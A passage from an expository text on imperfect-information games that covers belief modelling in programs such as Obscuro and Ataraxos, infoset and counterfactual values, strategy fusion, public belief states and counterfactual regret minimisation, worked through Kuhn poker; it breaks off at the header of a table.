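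The simplest approach uses only the rules. Morenville and Piette (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, represent a belief as a set of constraints on the hidden pieces. In Stratego, for example, a piece that has moved cannot be a bomb or the flag. They compared programs that guess at random within the constraints with programs that also estimate how probable each identity is. In 1,000 matches per pairing, on a small version of Stratego and a bidding game called Goofspiel, the programs with probabilities won between 50.1 and 50.9 per cent against otherwise identical programs that guessed at random, a difference that chance alone could produce. But the experiment doesn't measure the value of beliefs in the Bayesian sense, because the programs estimate probabilities by counting the arrangements that the constraints allow, without considering how the opponent plays. In Kuhn poker, both methods would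 assign the jack and the king probability 1/2 each after a bet, because the rules allow a bet with either card.

*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess. Obscuro keeps a full list of the positions that fit its observations, usually up to a million. At each move it draws at most a few hundred of them at random, then builds and solves a small game around them. In 1,000 games against the previous best program, it won 834, drew 33 and lost 133, a score of 85.1 per cent. It also played at a superhuman level against people.

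A program can also learn which positions to search. Li, Guei and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained a neural network to place a player's observations and the true position close together in an abstract space, then used it to choose the candidate positions closest to what the player had seen. The program searches one tree for all the chosen positions. It was rated 291 Elo points higher than an earlier program of the same family in Phantom Go and 136 points higher in Dark Hex, two board games in which players cannot see the opponent's stones. Both the new search and the better choice of positions contributed to these gains.

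Particle filters, a standard tool in robotics and tracking, come closer to Bayes' rule. They represent a belief as a large collection of weighted particles, each of which is one guess at the hidden state. After each observation, the filter multiplies every particle's weight by the probability of that observation given the guess, and it occasionally duplicates heavy particles and discards light ones. If player 1 holds the queen and uses 1,000 particles, half would start as the jack and half as the king. When player 2 bets, the weight of each jack falls to a third and the weight of each king stays the same, so the odds of jack to king become one to three.

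Duplication adds no new guesses, so after many rounds the collection can shrink to a few distinct states. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) calls this impoverishment. *Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of it by compressing the belief into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which the program generates fresh particles at each step. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* uses this method to plan ahead. The method can still fail if one surprising observation eliminates nearly all the particles, but in practice this happens only in extreme cases, such as a very informative observation in a situation far from those the program met in training.

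Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, so no program can list them. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built Ataraxos, which trains a belief network on games it plays against itself. The true positions of the pieces are known in those games, so the network can learn to predict the opponent's pieces one after another from what a player has seen. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from the network and plays out its candidate moves in each. In its match settings, it ran 1,000 trials of up to 40 moves and took about 1.26 seconds per move. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars.

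The belief network in Ataraxos approximates the beliefs that would be correct if the opponent played as Ataraxos does. A human opponent may make moves that never occur in self-play, which creates a practical version of the zero-probability infoset. Sokota and colleagues reduce the problem by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, which helps it cope with unfamiliar positions. The trembles used to define consistency serve a similar purpose by providing a belief after moves that the strategy never makes. The network, however, follows no explicit rule after such moves, and its belief depends on how well it generalises.

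A program that treats its belief as fixed can choose an exploitable strategy even when the belief is accurate. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) illustrate this in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* with a version of matching pennies in which player 1 gets 1 if both coins show heads, 2 if both show tails and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium both players choose heads two-thirds of the time. If player 1 assumes the opponent will always play this way, every strategy earns him 2/3, so he may as well always choose heads. An opponent who notices can then switch to tails and leave him with 0. Similarly, when player 2 in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet, she could correctly believe that player 1 has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4, and conclude that she may always fold. Player 1 could then profit by bluffing with every jack.

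A safer method lets the opponent reconsider her earlier choices. It adds a decision before the part of the game the program will solve, where the opponent either enters that part or takes a fixed payoff. The program then weights the starting nodes by its own reach and chance's, leaving out the opponent's. Kubicek and colleagues train a network to generate such nodes as sequences of moves. The network trains on ordinary self-play, where nodes appear in proportion to their full reach, and a correction divides out the opponent's contribution. Training continues while the program revises its strategy, because a belief based on the old strategy would not fit the new one.

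In Battleship, programs that reasoned further during play in this way won more than 80 per cent of games against an opponent that did not. In the large games, the methods that take the opponent's past strategy as fixed often did better than the safer method, despite having no guarantee against exploitation. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the added decision slows learning, and they note that results against one opponent are an imperfect measure of how a strategy would do against the opponent best able to exploit it.

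## The value of an information set

A player at an information set has a belief about which node play has reached, and each node has a value for her. The value of the information set is the average of these node values, weighted by her belief. It is the payoff she can expect from that point on.

### Infoset values and action values

Fix a strategy profile. The value of infoset $I$ to the player $i$ who moves there is

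$$V_i(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \mu(h \mid I)\, v_i(h).$$

The value of an action $a$ at $I$ is a similar average over the positions that follow the action:

$$Q_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \mu(h \mid I)\, v_i(ha),$$

where $ha$ is the node or leaf that $a$ leads to from $h$. The player takes $a$ with the same probability $b(I,a)$ at every node of the infoset, so the infoset value is also an average of the action values, $V_i(I) = \sum_a b(I,a)\,Q_i(I,a)$.

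When player 1 picks up the queen in Kuhn poker, his infoset is {QJ, QK}, and the two nodes are equally likely. Under the fixed profile QJ is worth 5/6 to him and QK is worth −3/2, so the infoset is worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac56 + \tfrac12 \cdot \left(-\tfrac32\right) = -\tfrac13.$$

With the jack his two nodes are worth −5/6 and −7/6, which average to −1, and with the king both are worth 7/6. He draws each card a third of the time, so the game is worth (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18 to him.

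The table gives the values at all twelve infosets to the player who moves there.

| Infoset | Bet or call | Check or fold | Infoset value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, jack, opening | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1, queen, opening | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Player 1, king, opening | 7/6 | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| Player 1, jack, after check and bet | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1, queen, after check and bet | −1 | −1 | −1 |
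| Player 1, king, after check and bet | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2, jack, after a check | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 2, queen, after a check | −1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Player 2, king, after a check | 14/11 | 1 | 14/11 |
| Player 2, jack, after a bet | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 2, queen, after a bet | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 2, king, after a bet | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The values of player 2's six infosets also average to the value of the game, but with unequal weights, because play reaches some infosets more often than others. Out of every 36 hands, she faces a check 9 times with the jack, 8 times with the queen and 11 times with the king, and she faces a bet 3 times with the jack, 4 times with the queen and once with the king. The weighted average is her expected profit, 1/18. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) prove that this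 kind of weighted average gives the value of the game for any collection of a player's infosets that every play passes through exactly once.

When chance or the other players' strategies make an infoset unreachable, Bayes' rule gives no belief over its histories with which to average their values, so authors adopt a convention. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues let every player tremble towards all actions equally and take the limit, a choice they admit is ad hoc. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*, set the value to 0. The convention can matter, since equal trembles would rule out the Kuhn poker equilibrium in which player 1 never bets.

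### The recursion over a player's own infosets

One can also calculate an infoset's value from the infosets that come next for the same player, without going back to individual nodes. For player 1 with the queen, who always checks, two things can happen. Player 2 has the jack half the time and checks it with probability 2/3, so with probability 1/3 there is a showdown, which he wins for one chip. With probability 2/3 she bets, and he reaches his second infoset, which is worth −1. His first infoset is therefore worth

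$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot (-1) = -\tfrac13,$$

the same as before.

For the general rule, let $N(I,a)$ contain the infosets of player $i$ that can come next after she takes $a$ at $I$, and count each leaf where play can end before she moves again as an infoset of its own, worth its payoff. Let $\pi_{-i}(J)$ be the total counterfactual reach of infoset $J$. With perfect recall,

$$V_i(I) = \sum_{a} b(I,a) \sum_{J \in N(I,a)} \frac{\pi_{-i}(J)}{\pi_{-i}(I)}\, V_i(J).$$

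The fraction is the probability that chance and the other players bring play to $J$ after she takes $a$. For the queen, $\pi_{-i}(I)$ is 1/3 at the opening and $\pi_{-i}(J)$ is 2/9 at the second infoset, so the fraction equals the 2/3 above.

The rule follows from writing the value of each node $h$ in $I$ as an average over the next nodes $g$ where she moves or play ends. Her belief in $h$ is $\pi_{-i}(h)/\pi_{-i}(I)$. Multiplying this by the probability that the others bring play from $ha$ to $g$ gives $\pi_{-i}(g)/\pi_{-i}(I)$. The value $V_i(J)$ of an infoset $J$ is the average of its node values weighted by $\pi_{-i}(g)/\pi_{-i}(J)$, so the terms for the nodes $g$ in $J$ add up to $V_i(J)\,\pi_{-i}(J)/\pi_{-i}(I)$.

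This argument depends on perfect recall in two places. Perfect recall makes the player's own reach probability the same at every node of $I$, so that probability cancels from her belief. It also ensures that every node of $J$ follows the same action at $I$, so the nodes of $J$ that follow $I$ make up all of $J$.

The rule fails in the forgotten coin game, where the player must guess a coin flip that she saw but has forgotten. Suppose she always plays on and always guesses heads. Her guessing infoset has two equally likely nodes, worth 1 and 0, so its value is 1/2. Her plan is worth 1 just after she has seen heads and 0 just after she has seen tails. The recursion would give 1/2 in both cases, because the value of the guessing infoset is an average over a node that follows heads and a node that follows tails.

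The recursion implies that the value of a player's infoset depends on her own strategy only from that infoset onwards. It depends on the other players' strategies throughout the game, since their earlier choices determine her belief at the infoset. Without perfect recall, her own earlier choices also affect the value. Kroer and Sandholm call this the most important consequence of imperfect recall, and in such games they weight the nodes by their full reach probabilities, including the player's own part.

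### Strategy fusion

A player who wants the best action at an infoset has to average first and choose afterwards. She looks for the action with the highest $Q_i(I,a)$, and she can't pick the best action at each node, because she doesn't know which node she is at. In Garrido-Merchán's game of guessing an unseen coin, the best guess at each node is worth 1, but either guess is worth only 1/2 at the infoset. In general,

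$$\max_a \sum_{h \in I} \mu(h \mid I)\, v_i(ha) \;\le\; \sum_{h \in I} \mu(h \mid I)\, \max_a v_i(ha).$$

The two sides are equal if one action is best at every node the player thinks possible. For example, in Kuhn poker player 2 should call a bet with the king whatever player 1 has. But with the queen she would like to call against the jack, winning two chips, and fold against the king, losing one. If she believes player 1 has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4, doing so would be worth 1/4 · 2 + 3/4 · (−1) = −1/4 to her. Since she must play the same way against both cards, the information set is worth only −1. Seeing player 1's card would therefore gain her 3/4 of a chip.

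Using the right-hand side in place of the left-hand side is an error called strategy fusion, because it merges strategies for different nodes into one that the player can't carry out. *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* credits the analysis to Ian Frank and David Basin, who studied bridge in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996). Bridge programs had long relied on Perfect Information Monte Carlo search, which deals the hidden cards at random many times, solves each deal as if all the cards lay face up, and averages the results for each possible move. *The αµ Search Algorithm* reports that the best bridge and Skat programs used this method.

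This method does average before it picks its immediate move, so it would correctly value a guess about a hidden coin at 1/2. The error affects later moves. Suppose the player can take a sure payoff of 3/4 or go on to guess the coin. The program evaluates each random deal with the coin's position known, so the guess is always right and going on is valued at 1. The program therefore chooses a guess worth 1/2 over the sure 3/4.

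*Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reduces the error by keeping the infosets intact for a few moves before solving each deal with all cards visible. In the example, postponing by one move is enough, because the program then treats the guess as a single decision and takes the sure payoff. The change helped most in games where strategy fusion is most severe.

The αµ paper names a second fault, non-locality, which means the right move at one position can depend on what the opponent would have done elsewhere in the tree. A program that deals the hidden card at random after a bet in Kuhn poker has this fault because it ignores how often player 1 would have bet with each card.

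Some strategy fusion may be tolerable if it happens far enough ahead. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program of Zhang and Sandholm, keeps the infosets intact in its search tree. At the edge of the tree, it scores positions with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, which evaluates them as if both players could see the whole board for the rest of the game. Obscuro still beat the top-ranked human player.

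### The one-shot deviation principle

Infoset values also make it easier to test whether a strategy is optimal. Suppose a player has perfect recall and the other players' strategies are fixed. By the one-shot deviation principle, if she cannot gain at any infoset by changing only what she does there, she cannot gain by changing her whole plan from any infoset onwards.

The proof works backwards through the recursion. At an infoset that no other infoset of hers can follow, she can change only her action there. Take an earlier infoset $I$, and suppose that her plan is already the best possible at every infoset that can come next. Changing her later actions can't raise the values $V_i(J)$ or affect their weights, which come only from chance and the other players. The most she can get at $I$ is therefore the highest $Q_i(I,a)$. She already gets that, since otherwise she could gain by changing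 her action at $I$ alone.

The table of infoset values is therefore a quicker way to check that the fixed profile is an equilibrium. In each row, the profile gives positive probability only to actions with the highest value. Player 1 has 64 pure strategies, but six comparisons are enough to show that none of them does better against player 2's strategy. Six more comparisons show the same for player 2.

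Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, a player faces an ordinary problem of maximisation over time. Battigalli's *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (2026) proves the corresponding result for finite games in which players observe all past actions. No single change improves a plan exactly when the plan can be found by working back from the end, and such a plan is optimal from every point on.

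When actions are hidden, the proof also requires the player's belief at $J$ to follow by Bayes' rule from her belief at $I$. Otherwise, the values she assigns to her later choices will differ between the two infosets. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996) showed in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* that a weak consistency condition of this kind is enough, so the full limit of trembles that Kreps and Wilson require isn't needed.

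If the player forgets her own moves, no condition on beliefs is enough to make the principle hold. Suppose the payoffs in the left-right game are 1 for left then up, 2 for right then down, and 0 otherwise. A player who plans left and up gets 0 if she changes either move alone, but 2 if she changes both. *Imperfect-Recall Games* calls such a plan a multiselves equilibrium, since it would be an equilibrium if a different person made each move. The loss from keeping this plan grows without bound as the payoff for right then down increases.

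She can also get stuck with a randomised plan. If she goes left with probability 2/3 and up with probability 2/3, then left and right are each worth 2/3 to her at the start, and up and down are each worth 2/3 later on. She gains nothing by changing either probability alone, yet this plan is worse than both of the others.

The proof fails here because her belief at the second infoset depends on her first move. If she plans to go left and then up, she is sure that she went left, so up is worth 1 and down is worth 0. If she had planned to go right, she would be sure that she was at the other node, where down is worth 2. The best action at the second infoset therefore changes with the plan she is assessing. This can't happen with perfect recall, so, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, a player can work out her best later decisions before settling the earlier ones.

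### An infoset has no value on its own

In chess, a position has a value that does not depend on how the players got there. An infoset's value does depend on this, even if everyone plays perfectly from then on. Suppose player 1 bets the jack with probability $j$, bets the king with probability $k$ and never bets the queen. When player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, she believes that he has the jack with probability $j/(j+k)$. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so it is worth

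$$\frac{2(j-k)}{j+k}.$$

Calling is worth 2 chips if he bets only with the jack, 0 if he bets both cards equally often, −1 if he bets the king three times as often as the jack, and −2 if he bets only with the king. Folding is always worth −1. With best play, her infoset is therefore worth between −1 and 2 chips, depending on how he bets, although its nodes and payoffs stay the same.

Player 1 holds only one card in any hand, so one of the two probabilities describes what he would have done with a card he doesn't have. Sokota and colleagues make the general point that, with hidden information, a decision's value depends on what players would have done in situations that never arose, since this affects what each of them can infer.

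The value of an action can even depend on how often the player takes it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gains one point and the loser loses one, or two points each if either player chooses scissors. In the tree, player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing that move. Each player's optimal strategy is to choose rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent.

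When both play this way, all three nodes after player 1's move are worth 0. A program that looked one move ahead and used these values might therefore always choose rock, and an opponent who noticed could beat it with paper every time.

Instead of a fixed number for each node, the program needs player 2's infoset value as a function of her belief. If player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, her three moves are worth $2s - p$, $r - 2s$ and $2p - 2r$ to her, so the infoset is worth

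$$V_2(r,p,s) = \max\{\,2s-p,\; r-2s,\; 2p-2r\,\}.$$

Player 1 wants this to be as small as possible. It can't be negative, because the three terms, weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, always add up to 0. For it to equal 0, none of the terms may be positive, so $2s \le p \le r \le 2s$. Then $p = r = 2s$, which gives the optimal 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

### Public belief states

The function $V_2$ takes a belief as input, and games with private cards need a belief for each player. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a thought experiment to show what the input should be. Suppose that neither player in Kuhn poker may look at a card, but a referee sees both. On his turn, player 1 announces a probability of betting for each card he might have, such as 1/6 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 1/2 for the king. The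 referee looks at player 1's actual card and bets for him with the probability announced for that card.

This is strategically the same game, provided that the players in the original know each other's strategies. But nobody has private information in the new version, so it is a game of perfect information. A position in it, called a public belief state, consists of the public history and a probability distribution over what each player privately knows in the original game.

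The table shows the two public belief states that can follow player 1's opening move under the fixed profile. Each row gives the probabilities of the six deals and the average of player 1's node values, weighted by those probabilities.

| Opening move | JQ | JK | QJ | QK | KJ | KQ | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 5/28 | 5/28 | 6/28 | 6/28 | 3/28 | 3/28 | −1/4 |
| Bet | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

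Anyone who knows the strategies can calculate these numbers without seeing a card. A player who sees a card gets her own belief by keeping only the deals that fit it. After a check, player 2 with the queen keeps JQ and KQ, whose probabilities of 5/28 and 3/28 rescale to 5/8 and 3/8. Player 1 checks 7/9 of the time and bets 2/9, so the value of the game is 7/9 · (−1/4) + 2/9 · 5/8 = −1/18. This is again an average over the positions that come next, as it is in chess.

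Brown and colleagues note that every public belief state in a two-player zero-sum game has a unique value when both players play an equilibrium from there on, but the values of the infosets within it need not be unique. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, if player 1 chooses optimally, any reply is equally good for player 2. If she replies with paper, his infosets after choosing rock, paper and scissors are worth −1, 0 and 2 to him. If she replies with her own optimal mixture, all three are worth 0. In both cases the average, weighted by how often he chooses each move, is 0.

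Infoset values are still useful for finding a strategy, because they show which way to change it. Suppose player 1 starts from a trial strategy that chooses each move a third of the time. Player 2's best reply is rock. Against rock, player 1's rock is worth 0, paper 1 and scissors −2, so player 1 should play scissors less and paper more. Brown and colleagues prove that infoset values are in general a slope of this kind for the value of the public belief state.

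### Value functions at a depth limit

A chess program searches a few moves ahead, estimates the value of each position at the edge of its search, and works back from those estimates. Public belief states allow a similar search in games with hidden information. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) defines a player's range as a probability distribution over her possible information sets, given what is public. A value function takes the public state and both players' ranges, and returns a value for every information set of both players. When the search program adjusts its strategy, the ranges at the edge of the search change, so it has to apply the value function there again.

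Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues prove that public information is sufficient and necessary for calculating the values of information sets. To value one information set, a program must in general consider every information set compatible with the same public state. In their experiments in three games, a search that used a learned value function found strategies hard to exploit only when the function was close to optimal.

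*DeepStack* (2017) used neural networks as value functions at the end of a betting round in poker. The networks returned counterfactual values, which are infoset values multiplied by the infoset's total counterfactual reach. They were trained on randomly generated public belief states, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from randomly placed stones. Their program, ReBeL, learns from the belief states that arise in self-play. They prove that the method converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and ReBeL reached superhuman strength in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Student of Games* (2021) trained a network of the same kind, whose output also guides which moves to search, and applied one algorithm to games with and without hidden information.

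Brown, Sandholm and Amos avoid belief states at the edge of the search. At each infoset there, their program lets the opponent choose among a few complete strategies for the rest of the game, and each choice gives the nodes different values. In modified rock-paper-scissors, player 2 could choose among always playing rock, paper or scissors. She must make the same choice at all nodes she can't tell apart, since choosing separately at each node would be strategy fusion in her favour.

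In poker, giving the opponent fewer than ten strategies to choose from was enough for excellent play. The opponent chooses separately at each infoset, so ten strategies at 100 infosets make $10^{100}$ combinations. The resulting program beat two earlier top poker programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Recent systems build on both approaches. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) used value functions with a choice of strategies to compare ways of solving the rest of a game during play. A method that assumes the opponent's past strategy is fixed did well in the card game Goofspiel but badly in Liar's Dice, while the reverse was true of a method designed to guard against exploitation.

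*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) searches over public belief states in competitive Pokémon. Each player secretly picks four of six creatures, so there are 15 possibilities at first and at most six once the first two appear. The value network returns one value for each possibility. To reduce computation, the program assumes that the opponent knows everything about the program's side. It therefore plays cautiously and can't exploit what the opponent doesn't know. It won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three matches against people on a public ladder. Without search, its network lost even to a simple search program.

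These methods become impractical when there is too much hidden information, because the computation they need grows with the number of possibilities that the players' shared knowledge leaves open. In two-player Texas hold'em there are at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands. In Fog of War chess the number of positions can reach $10^{18}$, and Zhang and Sandholm show two positions that look unrelated but are linked by nine levels of reasoning about what each player thinks the other might think. Obscuro therefore leaves out positions that matter only at high levels of such reasoning. In theory this can lead to mistakes, but it usually works in practice.

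Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues, doesn't use public belief states. It estimates the value of each move from sampled arrangements, then shifts its strategy slightly towards the better moves. It limits the shift because the estimates assume that the opponent doesn't adapt to the change. The same approach set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the previous best programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*.

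Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, tested search without theoretical guarantees in Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game with about $2^{101}$ belief states. His program won 51.35 per cent of 10,000 games against ByteRL, the reigning champion, which doesn't search. Without search, it won 26.8 per cent. When Rubin attacked both programs in the same way, his held up better than ByteRL at every stage, although unsound search would be expected to make a program easier to exploit.

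## Counterfactual values and regret

The value of an information set is the payoff a player can expect once play has reached it. Its counterfactual value multiplies that payoff by the probability that chance and the other players would bring play there if she tried to reach it. Counterfactual values can be added across information sets and across repeated rounds of play. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the algorithm behind several breakthroughs in computer poker, depends on this additivity.

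### The definition and the normalising constant

The counterfactual values of an infoset $I$ and of an action $a$ there, for the player $i$ who moves, are

$$v_i^c(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, v_i(h), \qquad q_i^c(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, v_i(ha).$$

Take player 1 in Kuhn poker when he has checked the queen and faces a bet. Under the fixed profile he calls half the time, so the node is worth 1/2 to him if player 2 has the jack and −3/2 if she has the king. The counterfactual reaches are 1/18 and 1/6, so the counterfactual value is

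$$\tfrac{1}{18} \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac16 \cdot \left(-\tfrac32\right) = -\tfrac29.$$

The infoset value is −1, and the two differ by a factor of 2/9, the infoset's total counterfactual reach $\pi_{-i}(I)$. With perfect recall, the player's belief in a node is its counterfactual reach divided by this total, so, as Srinivasan and colleagues show,

$$V_i(I) = \sum_{h \in I} \frac{\pi_{-i}(h)}{\pi_{-i}(I)}\, v_i(h) = \frac{v_i^c(I)}{\pi_{-i}(I)}.$$

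The same step gives $Q_i(I,a) = q_i^c(I,a)/\pi_{-i}(I)$ for actions. The table lists both kinds of value for player 1.

| Player 1's infoset | Infoset value | Total counterfactual reach | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, opening | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Queen, opening | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/9 |
| King, opening | 7/6 | 1/3 | 7/18 |
| Jack, after check and bet | −1 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, after check and bet | −1 | 2/9 | −2/9 |
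| King, after check and bet | 2 | 1/18 | 1/9 |

The three opening entries in the last column add up to −1/18, the value of the game, without further weighting. Player 1's best situation is facing a bet with the king, but its counterfactual value is only 1/9 because player 2 seldom bets when player 1 holds the king.

The term "counterfactual value" refers to different quantities in different papers. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the idea as "counterfactual utility", which is divided by the total counterfactual reach and so equals the infoset value. The paper multiplies by the reach again when it defines regret. Most later papers, including Srinivasan and colleagues', leave out the division and call the result counterfactual value. Kroer and Sandholm use that name for the normalised quantity.

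In the unnormalised form, an infoset to which chance and the other players never bring play has counterfactual value 0, so the definition needs no convention for 0/0. The recursion over a player's infosets also needs no division, because an action's counterfactual value is the sum of the counterfactual values of the player's possible next infosets and of the endings reached before the player acts again. For example, when player 1 checks the queen, the hands in which player 2 checks the jack contribute 1/9 and player 1's second infoset contributes −2/9, for a total of −1/9.

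The main reason is that unnormalised values are correctly weighted when summed over several rounds. Suppose player 1 always checks the queen. In round one, player 2 bets the jack a tenth of the time after a check and never bets the king. In round two, she always bets the king and never the jack. When he faces a bet, calling is worth three chips more than folding in round one and one chip less in round two. The counterfactual reaches are 1/60 and 1/6, so the weighted gains from calling are 3/60 and −1/6, which add up to −7/60. Always calling therefore does worse over the two rounds than always folding. The unweighted gains add up to +2, which wrongly favours calling because it ignores how rarely he faces a bet in round one.

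The weight leaves out the player's own reach so that she can learn about situations she currently avoids. If player 1 always bets the king, his own reach after a check with the king is 0, and a weight that included his reach would give him no reason to revise his plan there. The counterfactual reach is still 1/18. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives this reason for weighting by the opponents' reach alone.

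### Splitting a change of strategy into local gains

Suppose player $i$ switches from a behaviour strategy $b$ to another, $b^*$, while everyone else's strategy stays the same. Her gain splits into contributions from each of her infosets.

To see this, follow a play under the new strategy and keep track of the old node value $v_i(h)$, the payoff she would expect if she went back to $b$ from that point on. This number starts at her old expected payoff and ends at the payoff of the leaf. When chance or another player moves, it doesn't change on average, because a node's value is the average of the values of the nodes that can follow. When she moves at a node $h$ in infoset $I$, it changes on average by $\sum_a b^*(I,a)\,v_i(ha) - v_i(h)$. Her total gain is the sum of these changes, each weighted by the probability that play gets to the node under the new strategy:

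$$u_i(b^*) - u_i(b) = \sum_I \sum_{h \in I} \pi_i^*(h)\,\pi_{-i}(h) \Big[\sum_a b^*(I,a)\,v_i(ha) - v_i(h)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is her own reach under the new strategy. So far the argument hasn't used perfect recall. With perfect recall, $\pi_i^*(h)$ is the same at every node of $I$, so it can leave the inner sum:

$$u_i(b^*) - u_i(b) = \sum_I \pi_i^*(I) \Big[\sum_a b^*(I,a)\,q_i^c(I,a) - v_i^c(I)\Big].$$

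The local counterfactual regret for action $a$ is $r_i(I,a) = q_i^c(I,a) - v_i^c(I)$, the counterfactual value player $i$ would gain by taking $a$ at $I$ instead of following $b$ there. The bracket is the average of these regrets, weighted by the new strategy's probabilities.

For example, suppose player 2 always bets the jack after a check and otherwise follows the fixed profile. Player 1 always bets the queen, so he never uses his plan to call half the time if he checks and player 2 bets. He considers checking the queen and always calling instead.

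- **At the opening,** betting has a counterfactual value of 1/6 · 1 + 1/6 · (−2) = −1/6. Checking and then following the old plan has a counterfactual value of 1/6 · 1/2 + 1/6 · (−3/2) = −1/6, so the switch to checking gains nothing by itself.
- **After the check and bet,** the counterfactual reach is 1/6 against each card. Calling is worth 1/6 · 2 + 1/6 · (−2) = 0, folding is worth −1/3, and the old plan is worth −1/6. The regrets are therefore +1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding.

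His own reach at the second infoset is 1 under the new strategy, so the total gain is 0 + 1/6. Direct calculation gives the same gain, since his hands with the queen used to contribute −1/6 of a chip to his average result and now contribute 0. The gain at the second infoset counts in full even though his old strategy never reached it.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, an inequality, by working back from the end of the game. Perfect recall ensures that different actions at an infoset lead to separate sets of later infosets. *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (2022) replaces the old strategy with the new strategy, one step at a time from the start of the game, and needs perfect recall for the same reason.

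### From local regrets to overall regret

Now let the players repeat the game for $T$ rounds and change their strategies as they go. A player's average overall regret is the amount per round by which the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have beaten the strategies she used:

$$R_i^T = \max_{b^*} \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u_i(b^*, \sigma_{-i}^t) - u_i(\sigma^t)\big].$$

Here $\sigma^t$ is the profile in round $t$ and $\sigma_{-i}^t$ the part of it that belongs to the others. Applying the decomposition to each round gives a sum over infosets. The comparison strategy $b^*$ is the same in every round, so her own reach under it can leave the sum over rounds as well. Writing $R_i^T(I,a)$ for the average of the local regrets over the $T$ rounds,

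$$R_i^T = \max_{b^*} \sum_I \pi_i^*(I) \sum_a b^*(I,a)\,R_i^T(I,a) \;\le\; \sum_I \max\Big\{0,\ \max_a R_i^T(I,a)\Big\}.$$

The inequality holds because her own reach is at most 1 and an average over actions is at most the largest entry. This is the central theorem of Zinkevich and colleagues, which bounds overall regret by the sum of the positive local regrets. A player can therefore keep her overall regret small by minimising regret at each infoset separately. The bound relies on perfect recall, as *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) points out. Some later accounts, such as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), state the theorem with unnormalised values and total regret, not divided by $T$.

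In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are below $\varepsilon$, their average strategies form a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating. Adding the two regrets cancels the players' winnings, because in each round one player wins what the other loses. The sum is therefore the total that the players could gain by best responding to each other's average strategy.

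The average has to weight each round by the player's own reach:

$$\bar b_i(I,a) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)\, b^t(I,a)}{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)}.$$

This is the conversion used in the proof of Kuhn's theorem, applied to a player who draws one of her $T$ strategies at random before play. It weights each strategy's plan for an infoset in proportion to her own reach probability there under that strategy.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

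Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) applies this theorem directly. In each round, the algorithm goes through the game tree under the current strategies, computes the local regret for every action at every infoset, and adds it to a running total. It then chooses the next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total and gives every other action probability 0. If no total is positive, all actions get equal probability.

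In the example above, player 1 planned to call half the time, and his regrets were +1/6 for calling and −1/6 for folding. Only his total regret for calling is positive, so he calls every time in the next round. The table continues the calculation for five rounds. Player 2 updates how often she bets the jack after a check in the same way, and everything else follows the fixed profile.

| Round | Player 2 bets the jack | Player 1 calls with the queen | Regret for calling | Regret for folding | Total for calling | Total for folding |
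|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
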